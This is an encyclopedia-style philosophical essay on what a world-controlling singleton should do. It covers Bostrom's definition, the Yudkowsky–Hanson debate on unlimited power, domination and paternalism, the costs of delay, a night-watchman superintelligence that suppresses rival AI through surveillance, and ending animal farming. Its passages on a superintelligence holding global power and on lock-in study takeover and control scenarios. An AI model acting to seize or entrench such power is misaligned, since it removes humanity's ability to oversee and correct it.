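# What a singleton with near-total power should and should not do

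## What a singleton is and what unchecked power changes

A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, strong enough that nothing can threaten or overrule it. None has existed in recorded history. Philosophers are interested in the idea partly because new technology might one day make a singleton possible, and partly because it sharpens an old question about how power should be used. Political thought has mostly asked what rulers may do when they have rivals, limited means and subjects who can resist. A singleton would not face these limits, so much of the usual reasoning about power would not apply to it. Because it could pursue nearly any end, the main questions are which ends would be worth pursuing and what it would be wrong to do to people or animals along the way.

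### One agency at the top

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The term comes from set theory, where it means a set with one member. The agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the major features of its domain, including taxes and the division of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or aliens were within reach of the planet. Several singletons could exist at once, as long as they were too far apart to affect one another.

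The definition leaves open what kind of thing the agency is. It could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. Bostrom also includes cases with no ruler. All advanced cultures might come to hold the same values and act on them together. Or a moral code that requires its followers to favour one another might spread, because once enough people follow it and can check who else does, it is in everyone else's interest to join. Bostrom counts the result as a singleton if the code is detailed enough to coordinate action across the whole of society.

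A singleton could still contain many independent people and groups with conflicting aims, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants or their representatives could set its goals. A machine singleton might enforce a few background conditions, such as basic security, and otherwise go almost unnoticed. Bostrom thinks it is a mistake to assume that every singleton would share the faults of large bureaucracies. *Singleton*, an encyclopedia entry on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, also describes varied ways of life within strict limits, but adds that a singleton might wipe out the civilisation it came to rule.

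Bostrom's case for a singleton is that a good one could solve coordination problems, in which each party does what is sensible for itself and everyone ends up worse off. It could end arms races, which are expensive even when no war follows, and prevent a race to colonise space that would use up the resources the racers wanted. It could also stop a state or small group with a sudden technological lead from harming the rest or taking nearly everything. And it could change which traits and behaviours spread through the population, since evolution left alone might have horrible results.

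The main argument against a singleton is that it might turn out bad, and a whole civilisation would then go bad with it. States go bad too, but their neighbours limit the damage. A state that ruins its economy loses ground to competitors, people emigrate, other states intervene, foreign inventions spread, and foreign success gives reformers something to copy. A bad singleton would have no neighbours. It might also be permanent, since surveillance and mind control could let it stop every internal challenge before it grew. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might keep a variety of societies inside itself as a partial replacement for the missing neighbours. He also mentions two smaller drawbacks, extra layers of bureaucracy and the danger of trying to create a singleton by force while others can still fight back.

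All of this bears on whether to want a singleton, but it settles much less about what a singleton should do once the arms races stop. Each of the four advantages comes from preventing something, and a singleton could provide all four while treating people, or animals, in almost any way it liked.

### The excuses that power removes

In *What I Think, If Not Why*, a blog post from late 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined that a beneficial superintelligence ought to set up a world that runs on better rules, fade into the background, and shut itself down once nobody needed it. He added that this was only his own human idea and that he should not build it into a machine. He was in a long debate with the economist Robin Hanson about, among other things, whether an AI could improve itself very suddenly. LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* says the debate took place mainly on the blog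 *Overcoming Bias*. Hanson objected that many people would see an attempt to build an AI that takes over the world as an act of war against them.

Yudkowsky replied on 15 December 2008 in the post *Not Taking Over the World*. He asked Hanson to suppose that someone granted him unlimited power, and to say what he would do with it to avoid taking over the world.

Much of the post is about excuses. People with ordinary power defend what they do or don't do by pointing to their limits, and the thought experiment removes those limits. The plainest excuse is inability. A government that doesn't stop a disease can say that it has no cure, but someone with unlimited power can't say that he wanted to help and couldn't. He can only say that he *shouldn't* help, which Yudkowsky thinks is harder to establish.

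Unlimited power also removes the excuse of necessity. A general who bombs a crowded bridge may argue that nothing else would have stopped the enemy. Someone with unlimited power always has another option, so any harm he does in pursuit of a good result is one he chose.

Self-defence is perhaps the most politically important kind of necessity. Rulers commonly justify spies and prisons by the danger of revolt. A ruler whom nobody can hurt cannot cite that danger, and if he watches and restrains his subjects anyway, he is, in Yudkowsky's words, "simply a tyrant who enjoys power". He owes even his enemies the utmost consideration, because he does not need to crush them.

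The post also stipulates that the power works with perfect precision, so whoever holds it cannot excuse an outcome as a side effect. For example, someone who builds a powerful AI might say that any intelligence will follow its own interests, so humanity must now bargain with this one. But with perfect precision, he could have built a device that simply handed things over and was not sentient (it could not have experiences that feel good or bad). If he made a new person instead, he has to argue that making one was right.

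A perfectly precise power also can't defend a general law by saying that laws are too blunt to make exceptions. Yudkowsky invents a man called Fred the Deranged, who wants to spend all day giving himself electric shocks. A legislator might say that a law protecting everyone's freedom has to protect Fred's too, but a perfectly precise power could protect everyone's freedom except Fred's. This doesn't mean that anyone should stop Fred, only that a person who would leave him alone needs a reason that concerns Fred rather than the bluntness of laws.

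Finally, the post suspends the known laws of physics and allows any finite quantity, so one can't avoid the question by asking for more of something. If creating a quadrillion people is good, why not a quintillion? At some point one has to say what makes an individual life worth living, which having more capacity doesn't answer.

Readers complained in the comments that no real singleton would be in this position. One argued that even a machine with extremely advanced technology would have to obey physics, and that every extra bit of control over the world would require an extra bit of intrusion into it. Another thought that vast but finite power poses a much harder problem, because what would only be excuses under unlimited power become real decisions again, such as whether to watch for brewing conflicts and whether to let anyone else rise to power the same way the holder did.

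The complaint seems right, and Bostrom's definition strengthens it. His singleton is *able to prevent* threats, which is different from being immune to them. If its supremacy depends on inspecting laboratories, it has a reason to inspect them, and it can again use self-defence as an excuse, at least in some form. The heavier burden of proof from the thought experiment still applies. When a nearly all-powerful agency says "we couldn't", it will often mean "we could have, but only with more intrusion than we thought acceptable", and it would have to defend that moral judgement. Ignorance also remains an excuse in both versions, because power over matter brings no knowledge of what is good. Yudkowsky grants that someone who fears he would destroy the world is right to leave the power unused, though doing nothing has its own difficulties.

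### Judging the use of power

Hanson first answered a slightly different question, which was whether he would take such power. He imagined a dozen people standing around a ring of power on a pedestal. If they could make no deal and someone was about to grab the ring, he would grab it himself if he thought he would use it better than that person, accepting that the others might kill him before he reached it. Yudkowsky replied that Hanson had already been handed the ring, and that the question was what he would do with it.

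It helps to keep the two apart. A usurper can govern well and an elected world parliament can govern atrociously. The history doesn't become irrelevant, since an agency that people voted in on stated terms has promises to keep and one that seized power has victims to compensate. But neither fact tells the agency what to do about, say, malaria. (Whether anyone may go on holding such power is a further question again.)

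We should also distinguish an agent's ends, the states of affairs it wants to bring about, from its means, the things it does to get there. Suber (1999), in *Paternalism*, attributes the controversy over paternalism to its combination of benevolent ends and coercive means. Someone can fully share the end and still think the means are wrong.

An act is required if it would be wrong not to do it, forbidden if it would be wrong to do it, and otherwise optional. Inability normally keeps an act from being required, so an agent who can do more may be required to do more. Necessity normally makes an otherwise forbidden harm permissible, so an agent who never needs to do harm loses many of its permissions. As power grows and removes these excuses, fewer acts are optional, unless there are good reasons for restraint that don't depend on the agent's limits.

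Consent is the most obvious candidate for such a reason. To consent is to agree knowingly, with a real chance of refusing. Under a singleton, the chance of refusing is the harder condition to meet, because people who refuse may have nowhere else to go.

Paternalism means interfering with a person's choice, against that person's will, for that person's own good. This is close to the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, which gives anti-drug laws as an example. Suber requires only that the person has not consented, and *Internal and External Paternalism* goes further and includes interference that ignores a person's values. The difference matters for the machine that goes almost unnoticed, because people who never detect an interference can't oppose it, but they haven't consented to it either. Such a machine would escape the narrow definition by hiding, so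 it is worth asking whether people consented, as well as whether they openly objected.

*Paternalism* (2012), a Pomona College course handout, quotes the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill as holding that power may override the will of a member of what he called a civilised community only to prevent harm to others, and that the person's own good is not a sufficient reason. If Fred's shocks hurt only Fred, a follower of Mill therefore has the "shouldn't" that the thought experiment required. Someone who thinks Fred is too ill to choose will reply that he has no competent will to respect, and the two will then disagree about what counts as a competent will.

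Domination can exist without any interference. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) argues that an agent dominates your choice if it has the power to interfere in that choice more or less at will. He gives the example of an employer who could fire a worker for speaking about politics but lets the worker speak freely at election time. The worker's freedom to speak still depends on the employer's permission. Pettit thinks domination matters most when the power extends to choices that people need to flourish in their society, such as whom to associate with and where to live. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) uses the starker case of a slaver who is kind, or merely lazy, but still has his slaves at his mercy.

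By this test, a perfectly gentle singleton would dominate everyone in its domain if they had no control over it. A world republic might not, to the extent that its citizens could direct it. It is less clear whether a singleton without a ruler, such as a universal moral code, can dominate anyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pettit and Frank Lovett hold that only agents can dominate, while Dorothea Gädeke and Rafeeq Hasan think that norms and social systems can too. Pettit also reports Niko Kolodny's rival view that inferiority to another natural person is a more basic wrong than domination, and that ranking someone below a collective body is a kind of category mistake. If Kolodny is right, a world dictator wrongs people in a way that a parliament, and presumably a machine, does not.

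### Seven kinds of means

Any end that involves changing what people do can be approached in several ways. Take an ordinary one, getting people to smoke less.

| Kind of means | Everyday example | What changes for the smoker |
|---|---|---|
| Offering substitutes | A pharmacy sells nicotine gum | There is a new option |
| Paying | An employer gives a bonus to staff who quit | Quitting is worth more |
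| Persuading | A doctor explains what smoke does to the lungs | Beliefs about smoking |
| Punishing | A railway fines passengers who light up | Smoking costs more |
| Physically preventing | Hospital staff take cigarettes away at the door | Smoking is no longer possible there |
| Redesigning bodies or environments | A manufacturer removes most of the nicotine from its tobacco | Smoking no longer has the same effect |
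| Altering minds | A tablet dulls the craving | The desire to smoke |

Pettit counts four things as interference with a choice: removing an option, replacing it with a different one (typically by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, and credibly threatening to do any of these. Confiscation and fines qualify. Honest persuasion does not, though a doctor who lied about the risks would be misrepresenting an option. Gum and bonuses only add options, at least while the smoker can live without the bonus. If a singleton controlled every income, it could make a bonus very hard to tell from a threat.

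The tablet fits the scheme badly. It changes the person who is choosing, without removing or misrepresenting any of the options. Few people would object if the smoker asked a doctor for it, but most would object if someone put it in the water supply, and they would object more to the lack of consent than to any effect on people's options. So the kind of means used doesn't by itself determine whether an act is permissible.

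The kinds also differ in how much monitoring they need. A fine works only if someone detects the offence, so enforcing one across a whole world would take a great deal of surveillance. Removing nicotine from tobacco doesn't require watching smokers, but it affects everyone who buys tobacco, including those who would have paid the fine and kept smoking. It is not obvious which is more intrusive, and the answer may depend on the end being pursued, so the order of the table is not a ranking. Which kinds can work also depends on who is affected. A farmer can respond to an argument, a bonus or a fine, but his pigs can't follow an argument. To stop a wolf from hunting deer, a singleton would have to use substitutes, fences, redesign or changes to the wolf's mind.

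## Doing nothing, or only keeping the peace

The surest way to avoid misusing any of these means is to use none of them. The null action means holding unlimited power and choosing to change nothing with it. This is attractive to anyone worried about tyranny because it leaves everyone as free as they were before, but it also does nothing to reduce illness or poverty.

### Inaction as a choice

In the 2008 post asking Hanson what he would do with unlimited power, Yudkowsky argues against doing nothing. He quotes Epicurus as holding that a god who is able to prevent evil but unwilling to do so is malevolent. By this reasoning, a person who receives unlimited power and leaves it unused is in the same position, because people who had been dying of tuberculosis when nobody could save them all would now die because someone decided not to save them. Yudkowsky adds a remark by the computer scientist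 Peter Norvig, who compared refusing to act with refusing to let time pass.

He then qualifies this. Murderers would still be responsible for their murders and altruists would still deserve credit for their help, so not all responsibility falls on the holder of the power. He also thinks it stretches ordinary language to say that someone took over the world by leaving it alone, and he excuses inaction by people who don't trust themselves with the power. But he denies that doing nothing is the best use of the power. Leaving the decision to others doesn't avoid the problem either, because whoever does so is responsible for what follows and should be able to explain how that choice differs from doing nothing.

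The concession to self-distrust is narrow. Someone who fears redesigning human nature badly need not fear wiping out guinea worm. In a later exchange under the post, one commenter suggested looking for the smallest step with the lowest risk of failing to be a strict improvement. Another replied that anyone who minimises risk will tend to take small steps anyway, so specifying "smallest" adds nothing. The first commenter wanted to keep the redundancy as a precaution, because someone who has just acquired enormous power may judge risks badly. On either view, self-distrust counts against large, irreversible changes, but hardly at all against curing a parasitic infection.

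A better defence of the null action relies on the distinction between doing harm and allowing it. Most people think it is worse to drown a child than to fail to rescue one. The philosopher James Rachels attacked the distinction in 1975 with a pair of cases. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath to get an inheritance. Jones plans to do the same to his own cousin, but the child slips, hits his head and drowns while Jones watches. Rachels thought that Jones behaves no better than Smith, and concluded that the difference between killing and letting die does not matter in itself. Jones's case is unusually close to the null action because he, like a singleton, could save the child with almost no effort. But Jones wants the child dead, whereas a singleton might leave its power unused out of caution or respect.

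In ordinary morality, the distinction permits people to refuse to help when helping would require a great sacrifice, which is why nobody has to donate a kidney to a stranger. It also restricts how people may help, so a surgeon may not kill one patient to give his organs to five others, however easy the killing would be. The permission depends on how much the helper must sacrifice, so it doesn't apply to someone who can cure malaria by wishing. A powerful agent that can help without sacrifice therefore has a strong duty to do so, but is still restricted in how it may help.

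Help that requires no sacrifice from the helper may still do serious harm to someone else. One commenter pointed out that giving all individuals whatever they want would destroy every collectivist or traditional way of life, and that the people who valued those ways of life would curse whoever did it. That is a reason to withhold some kinds of help, but a defender of the null action still needs a reason to leave malaria alone.

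A singleton also may not be able to take the null action, because it keeps its position by preventing threats to it. If it really did nothing, its rivals would grow until it was no longer a singleton. Suppose it stops a laboratory from building a rival machine that would have cured cancer. To the patients who then die, the singleton is more like someone who blocked their ambulance than a passer-by who failed to help.

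### The price of waiting

Hanson's advice to a holder of unlimited power was "no sudden moves; think very carefully before doing anything". A reader replied that about 100 people die every minute. Another suggested bringing the dead back afterwards, though some of them might not want it, and a third suggested freezing the whole world while the holder thought things over. A singleton that has to obey the laws of physics could do neither.

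Two later commenters tried to quantify the harm of a three-week delay. One wanted an AI to spend that time improving humanity's judgement so that humanity could make the decision itself, even if it only reached the AI's original conclusion. He compared someone who finds the perfect house and moves in with someone forced to move there by a well-meaning authority. Assuming a population of 7 billion and a lifespan of 70 years, he estimated that the delay would mean the loss of about 6 million lives. He thought a share in the decision would make up for that loss if half of humanity would each give up six weeks of life to have it.

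The estimate of deaths is too high because it assumes a population that has stopped growing, while the real one is still growing and fairly young. *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023, since updated) puts deaths in 2025 at 63 million, in a population of about 8.2 billion. A table of United Nations data from Statistics Times (2025) gives 172,975 deaths a day, so about 3.6 million people would die in three weeks.

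The loss also depends on how long those people would otherwise have lived. The commenter's sum counts 70 years for each of them, which is too high if most are old and the singleton merely saves them from their present illness, and far too low if it can stop ageing. Bostrom (2026) calculates in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that people would live about 1,400 years on average if their yearly risk of death stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. Redoing the sum with 3.6 million deaths, and with half of the world's present population bearing the loss, gives very different results.

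| Further life that each person who dies would have had | Life-years lost in three weeks | What each payer would have to give up |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 73 million | About 6 days |
| 70 years | 254 million | About 3 weeks |
| 1,400 years | 5.1 billion | About 15 months |

The second commenter had noticed the same problem. He supposed that acting at once has a 50% chance of raising the average lifespan to a thousand years (52,000 weeks) and that he has a 1% chance of dying during a six-week wait. His expected loss from waiting is 0.01 × 0.5 × 52,000, or 260 weeks of life, rather than six. An average person's chance of dying in six weeks is lower, about 0.09% by the 2025 figures. That reduces the expected loss to about 23 weeks, which is still nearly four times the length of the wait.

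In reply, the first commenter argued that newborns replace the people who die, so total happiness barely changes. That would make waiting almost harmless, but the argument goes too far, because it would also make curing fatal conditions unimportant.

His other argument was stronger. If humanity might one day live on a million planets for a million years, a 1% chance of making a 1% difference to that future matters 100 million times as much as a year's delay on one planet. The second commenter answered that the same reasoning also counts against waiting, because even a minute chance of losing the opportunity during the wait has to be multiplied by the whole future.

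Both points fit into one inequality. Let *V* be the number of lives that depend on the outcome and *D* the number of deaths during the wait. Let *a* be the amount by which waiting lowers the chance of an irreversible catastrophe, and *b* the amount by which it raises the chance of losing everything in some other way. Waiting is worthwhile if (*a* − *b*) × *V* is greater than *D*. If *V* is astronomically large, *D* hardly matters, and the answer depends almost entirely on whether *a* is greater than *b*. But even someone who counts only the people alive today should accept a short wait fairly readily. Three weeks of deaths amount to about 0.044% of the world's population, so a wait of that length is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of killing everyone by more than about 1 in 2,300. A full year's wait would have to lower the risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points, and decades of deliberation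 would require very large reductions.

Bostrom does a more careful version of this sum for the decision to launch a superintelligence, considering only the interests of people who already exist. He compares the launch to risky surgery for a fatal disease. If people have 40 years left without the launch and 1,400 after a successful one, launching at once raises their life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone. This holds for any *x* below about 97%. If waiting makes the launch safer, the best delay is usually no more than a few years. It is longest when safety improves at an intermediate-to-slow pace, because people soon get most of the benefit of waiting if safety improves quickly, and gain little by waiting if it hardly improves. Caring less about the distant future also lengthens the best delay, at least if life after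 the launch is not much better than life before it.

The surgery comparison leaves out the fact that a patient normally chooses the operation for himself. A singleton would be choosing for billions of people, some of whom would accept a 10% risk of death to live for centuries while others would think the idea insane. Averaging their life expectancies does not settle who is entitled to take that risk for them. The comparison also assumes that people go on dying until the operation, but a powerful enough singleton might be able to stop the deaths first and deliberate afterwards.

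### Suspending death

The second commenter raised this possibility but immediately worried that stopping everyone from dying would itself be a large interference, since many people might prefer to choose survival rather than have it forced on them.

The policy would plainly be an imposition if people had no right to refuse it. A dying woman who is ready to die would have to stay alive because somebody else was still thinking. If people can refuse, the policy seems more like what a paramedic does for an unconscious stranger. The paramedic assumes that the stranger wants to live, because most people do and because wrongly saving someone is much easier to correct than wrongly letting them die, since a person who wanted to die can still do so later. The singleton would also have to treat pain and illness, because keeping people alive in agony would be cruel.

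Even so, some of the imposition would remain. At present most people die without deciding to. If death came only to those who asked for it, a religious believer who accepts a natural death but regards suicide as a sin would lose the only kind of death she thinks permissible. The singleton could reduce this problem by letting people refuse in advance to be kept alive, as patients now refuse resuscitation. Someone would still have to decide for infants and people with severe dementia.

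How much this matters depends on how long the suspension lasts. With 132 million births a year and no deaths, the population would grow almost twice as fast as it does now. The extra growth would be negligible over three weeks, but at a constant number of births the population would double in about 62 years. Dictators would also stop dying, and a ruler's death is one of the more reliable ways dictatorships change. Suspending death for a few weeks, if anyone could easily refuse, seems a much smaller wrong than letting 3.6 million people die, if it is wrong at all. Permanently ending involuntary death may well be better still, but it would remake families, property and politics, so a singleton that did it could not claim to be leaving things as they were.

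### The night watchman

Another kind of restraint is to stop violence and leave nearly everything else alone. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, by an AI alignment researcher, proposes that a leading country or coalition, perhaps under a treaty between the United States and China, build one artificial superintelligence (ASI) whose main job is to keep the peace. The author expects the arrival of the first ASIs to be dangerous even if people know how to control them. If many groups had powerful AI, a small one could commit bioterrorism, and if only one country had it, its rivals might start a nuclear war to avoid falling permanently behind.

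The singleton's first duty would be to stop invasions and mass-casualty attacks. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the singleton would warn Russia that the invasion could not succeed, and if Russia went ahead, the singleton would destroy the weapons without injuring anyone. National police would still handle individual murders. The singleton would also stop others from building a superintelligence that could defeat it, or inspect such systems closely enough to be sure they were safe. To avoid holding back technology forever, it would keep improving itself and raise the level of AI it could safely allow.

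The machine would also have duties beyond keeping the peace. It would block early claims to space. The author imagines a treaty of 1700 in which England gave up Canada in exchange for the whole Milky Way outside the Earth, and argues that nobody today should honour it, because the powers of 1700 didn't speak for later people and didn't know what they were giving away. A commenter replied that everyone would ignore such a treaty by now. That is probably true of a claim on paper, but a country that sent out self-sustaining probes could occupy what it claimed. The machine would also stop extortion in negotiations between countries. This duty seems much harder to define because, as the same commenter noted, most bargaining uses some kind of leverage.

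All this requires surveillance. The author wants as little of it as possible and expects armies to be easy to spot and bioterrorists somewhat harder. The amount needed depends on how cheap the weapons become. If anyone could make a plague in a kitchen, the machine would have to monitor kitchens. One commenter suggested an AI inspector that looks only for self-replicating weapons and then loses its memory of everything else it saw, which no human inspector could do. Another replied that people would have little reason to believe the inspector did only this, and that governments would be tempted to use the searches for other purposes once they had a precedent.

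Someone also has to decide what the rules mean. The author suggests leaving this to a court-like body or a simulated panel of people, or instructing the machine to follow whatever fair bargain the world's powers would strike in proportion to their strength. The last option would build existing inequalities of power into every unclear case. Changing the machine's duties or retiring it would require a consensus among the major powers. The rules wouldn't name the United States or China, because either country might be unimportant in a hundred years. The author sees the arrangement as a temporary way to keep humanity safe during something like a long reflection (a secure period for settling values before making irreversible choices).

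### Other minimal guardians

The name "night-watchman" comes from political philosophy. Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), defended a minimal state that protects people against force, theft and fraud, enforces contracts and does little else. His state protects each individual, whoever the attacker is. The night-watchman machine mostly protects countries from one another and populations from catastrophe, so a man tortured by his own government could be entitled to protection under Nozick's principles and still get none from the machine. Nozick also thought that a state which forbids people to enforce their own rights by risky methods owes them compensation for the disadvantage. By the same reasoning, a machine that forbids others to build superintelligence should compensate them for what they lose, including the cures they might have found.

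Yudkowsky's "Sysop" of 2001, short for system operator, is closer to Nozick on whom to protect. He imagined a superintelligence that acts as an operating system for matter, so that nobody could use matter to harm another person without that person's consent. It would need far finer control than the night watchman, but it would protect the torture victim. It would rely almost entirely on physical prevention, with little need for threats or punishment.

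Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, proposed an "AI Nanny" in 2012. It would be only somewhat more intelligent than humans, and it would use worldwide surveillance and robots to delay the creation of anything much more intelligent until people understood the matter better. Unlike the night watchman, it would also work to end disease, involuntary death and shortages of basic goods, and it would have to hand over control within 200 years. Much of Yudkowsky's argument against doing nothing would therefore apply to the night watchman, unless the people it protects could soon cure diseases with the AI it permits.

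### Genocide, disputed land and peaceful tyranny

The proposal lists genocide among the catastrophes to prevent, so a national border would not protect a government that set out to exterminate a minority. It is harder to say how the machine would stop the killing. Destroying weapons stops an air force, but governments have also killed people by starving them. To prevent that, the machine would have to deliver food and perhaps administer the region while it did so, which goes far beyond a night watchman's role. And if it were slow to recognise a genocide, its ban on invasions would make things worse. Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia drove the Khmer Rouge from power and ended its mass killing. If the machine had stopped that invasion and done nothing else, it would have protected the Khmer Rouge.

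The rule against invasion doesn't settle who owns a disputed territory. The author would prefer that China not invade Taiwan, but accepts that the founders might have to write an exception into the rules to get China to agree. One commenter asked what the machine would do if China sent police officers to Taiwan to make arrests. The answer depends on whether Taiwan is part of China, and a machine that keeps the peace by freezing the present situation decides that question in favour of whoever holds the land.

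The exception for Taiwan is also hard to reconcile with the argument about the Milky Way. The author rejects the imaginary treaty of 1700 partly because the major powers had no right to speak for other people, yet the exception would be a bargain among major powers that sacrifices the interests of people in Taiwan. A compromise can be stable and benefit everyone who signs it while being terrible for those who don't. The author is optimistic about compromise because the American states reached one in their constitution despite disagreeing about the slave trade, among other things. But that compromise prevented Congress from banning the import of slaves until 1808, and the enslaved people had no vote on it.

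A regime might torture dissidents and censor everything but invade nobody and commit no massacres. Each act of torture looks like a crime that the proposal leaves to national governments. But the machine is also supposed to prevent entrenched authoritarian rule that depends on AI, so it might remove a dictator whose secret police use AI and tolerate a crueller one whose secret police don't. The reason for this difference is that a dictatorship without AI can still fall, yet the machine would make that less likely too. It would rule out foreign intervention, and if it counted an armed uprising as large-scale violence, it would have to stop that as well. This protection would remove some of the regime's excuses for repression, but also some of its reasons to fear being overthrown.

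### Whether the watchman is already lock-in

Lock-in is a decision or arrangement that later people cannot reverse. Several readers of *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* thought that building the night-watchman would itself be lock-in. One called the plan a form of mass disempowerment, and could not see how something could be in charge of the world and also leave it alone. Another said the night-watchman would have to limit access to space, control AI, hold a monopoly on violence and carry out enough surveillance to stop any plot against it, which seemed alarmingly close to global authoritarianism. This reader preferred a future that emphasised freedom and faster progress on defensive technology, but might have been persuaded to accept several watchmen, perhaps with separate territories so that people could move to the one that suited them.

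The author replies that the role is too narrow to lock in much. The machine would not decide how to divide the universe or what kind of society to build, and it would let countries form a world government if they did so without coercion. Lock-in might still happen later, but the author hopes humanity would be wiser and safer by then. The author concedes that a badly written set of duties could cause lock-in, for example by naming particular countries.

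This is a reasonable answer to the worry that the machine would choose humanity's future, but it is less convincing about the machine's power. If retirement requires a consensus of the major powers, any one of them can keep the machine running, and the country that gains most from the frozen borders has the strongest reason to do so. Small countries and ordinary people would have no say. On Pettit's account of domination, the machine would dominate them however well it behaved, because they would have no control over its power to interfere. A fixed end date like the one in Goertzel's design would help, because the major powers would then need a consensus to keep the machine rather than to remove it. But Goertzel's machine would hand over to a more intelligent AI, so that deadline would not return power to people.

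## Ending the farming of animals

A night-watchman singleton, which prevents violence only against people, would leave slaughterhouses open. A singleton with wider aims would have to decide whether to protect farmed animals. Ending animal farming would affect far more beings than any policy for humans could, but most people have not asked for it.

### One day of farming

People slaughtered 87.9 billion land animals in 2024, 1.85% more than in 2023, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), which compiles United Nations data for animal advocates. The great majority were chickens. The count leaves out some deaths, such as those of male chicks in the egg industry, according to Our World in Data's *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year*.

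The United Nations records fish by weight, so researchers have to estimate the number of individuals. In *Estimating global numbers of farmed fishes killed for food annually*, Mood, Lara and colleagues (2023) estimate that 124 billion farmed fish were killed in 2019, with a range of 78 to 171 billion. The website Fishcount gives a far larger number for wild fish. About half of the wild catch becomes fishmeal and oil, much of which feeds farmed animals, so ending animal farming would also spare many wild fish.

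| Animals | Deaths in a year | In a day | In three weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land animals (2024) | 87.9 billion | 240 million | 5 billion |
| Farmed fish (2019) | 124 billion | 340 million | 7 billion |
| Wild-caught fish (average for 2000–2019) | 1.1–2.2 trillion | 3–6 billion | 63–127 billion |

Farms have to breed at least as many animals as they kill, so each day that a singleton waits before stopping the breeding adds about 240 million land animals that will spend their whole lives on farms before being slaughtered. Even if each animal is given only a thousandth of the moral weight of a human being, together they outweigh the people who die on the same day. A three-week pause for thought would therefore look much worse than it did when only human deaths counted.

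### Whether animals count

The philosopher Peter Singer argued in *Animal Liberation* (1975) for equal consideration of interests, which means that an interest counts equally whoever has it. This doesn't require treating pigs and people the same way, since a pig has an interest in avoiding pain but none in voting. If castration without anaesthetic hurts a piglet as much as some injury hurts a child, the piglet's pain is equally bad. Any sentient creature has interests. On this view farming animals is very hard to defend, because they lose nearly everything that would make their lives go well, while most of the people who eat them could eat something else.

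Singer's argument is strongest against suffering. He has been less sure about painlessly killing an animal that has no sense of its own future, because a farmer could replace it with another animal just as happy. Critics of present farms can mostly ignore this problem because few farms treat animals that well, but a singleton has to consider it because it could make every farm do so. If it gave hens a wood to live in and killed them in their sleep, a follower of Singer might have to accept farming them.

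Tom Regan wanted to abolish commercial animal farming rather than improve it. In *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983), he held that an animal with desires, memories, emotions and some sense of the future is the subject of a life that can go well or badly for the animal itself. He believed that every such creature has equal inherent value and that nobody may treat it as a mere resource, however much others would gain. His argument is most secure for mammals and less so for fish, whose mental lives are harder to establish, though he thought people should give animals the benefit of the doubt in unclear cases.

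Peter Carruthers denied that people owe animals anything directly. In *The Animals Issue* (1992), he defended contractualism, the theory that moral rules are the ones rational agents would agree on for living together. Animals can't make or follow agreements, so the rules protect them only indirectly. Torturing a dog is wrong because it upsets people who love dogs and shows a callousness that may extend to human beings. It would follow that an automated slaughterhouse wrongs no one if nobody sees or thinks about it.

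The usual objection is that babies and people with severe cognitive disabilities can't make agreements either. Carruthers replied that rational agents would protect all human beings anyway, because there is no sharp line between rational and non-rational humans, and because a society that denied people's children rights would be unstable. This gives babies rights, but they would apparently lose that protection if adults stopped caring about them and could draw the line precisely. That suggests the theory leaves out babies' own interest in not being hurt.

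A cruder kind of contract theory treats morality as a bargain for mutual advantage, in which each party refrains from harming those who could harm it back. It excludes animals because they can't retaliate, but people couldn't retaliate against a singleton either, so it would exclude them too. Carruthers avoids this result by making moral standing depend on rationality rather than strength.

A singleton doesn't need to be sure that Singer or Regan is right. If it thinks there is even a one in ten chance that a chicken's suffering matters for its own sake, animal farming is an enormous risk. If it ended animal farming and animals didn't matter, the harm would be lost livelihoods, traditions and favourite foods. Those losses are real, but the singleton could make up for many of them.

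### Why diet is not simply a personal choice

In a 2017 survey of Americans by the Sentience Institute, a research group, 97% agreed that whether to eat animals is a personal choice and that nobody has the right to tell them what to choose. No other statement in the survey received as much support, according to *Does the US public support radical action against factory farming*, by the think tank Rethink Priorities. Many of those who agreed would presumably call a ban on meat paternalistic.

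Banning bacon for the sake of pigs would not be paternalistic, as banning it to prevent heart attacks would be. Fred can say that his electric shocks hurt nobody else, but a pig farmer can say the same of his farming only if pigs don't count as somebody else, which is the point in dispute. Mill, whose principle protects Fred, supported laws against cruelty to animals on much the same grounds as laws protecting children.

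So the appeal to personal choice adds nothing to Carruthers's argument. If he is right, a ban would restrict people without protecting anyone they owe a direct duty to. If he is wrong, personal choice doesn't justify harming a pig for food, just as it doesn't justify a parent beating a child. Even then, someone permitted to stop a harm must do so in a decent way.

### Banning, breeding, paying and replacing

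An immediate ban on slaughter would save the most animals from an early death. It would also leave many people without a reliable source of protein, unless the singleton could replace the food at once. Herders on dry grassland, for example, can't easily switch to growing soybeans. Enforcing a complete ban would also mean watching every garden for hens, which is close to the monitoring of kitchens that made the night watchman worrying.

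A halt to breeding is slower but easier to police, because most chicks come from large hatcheries and farmers breed many of their larger animals by artificial insemination. It also gives people some warning. A chicken egg takes three weeks to hatch and a meat chicken lives for about six more, so fresh chicken would run out after about nine weeks. Pork would last about ten months and beef about two years. These estimates assume that slaughter continues in the meantime, so the policy would not help the animals already alive. A singleton could also ban slaughter, but would then have to feed tens of billions of animals that no longer earn anyone money.

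Either policy would ruin many farmers, and the obvious remedy is to pay them. Britain paid slave owners when it abolished slavery in most of its empire. The Slavery Abolition Act of 1833 provided £20 million for them, around 40% of the government's yearly spending, and nothing for the people they had enslaved. Most of the freed people had to keep working for their former owners, largely unpaid, as so-called apprentices until 1838.

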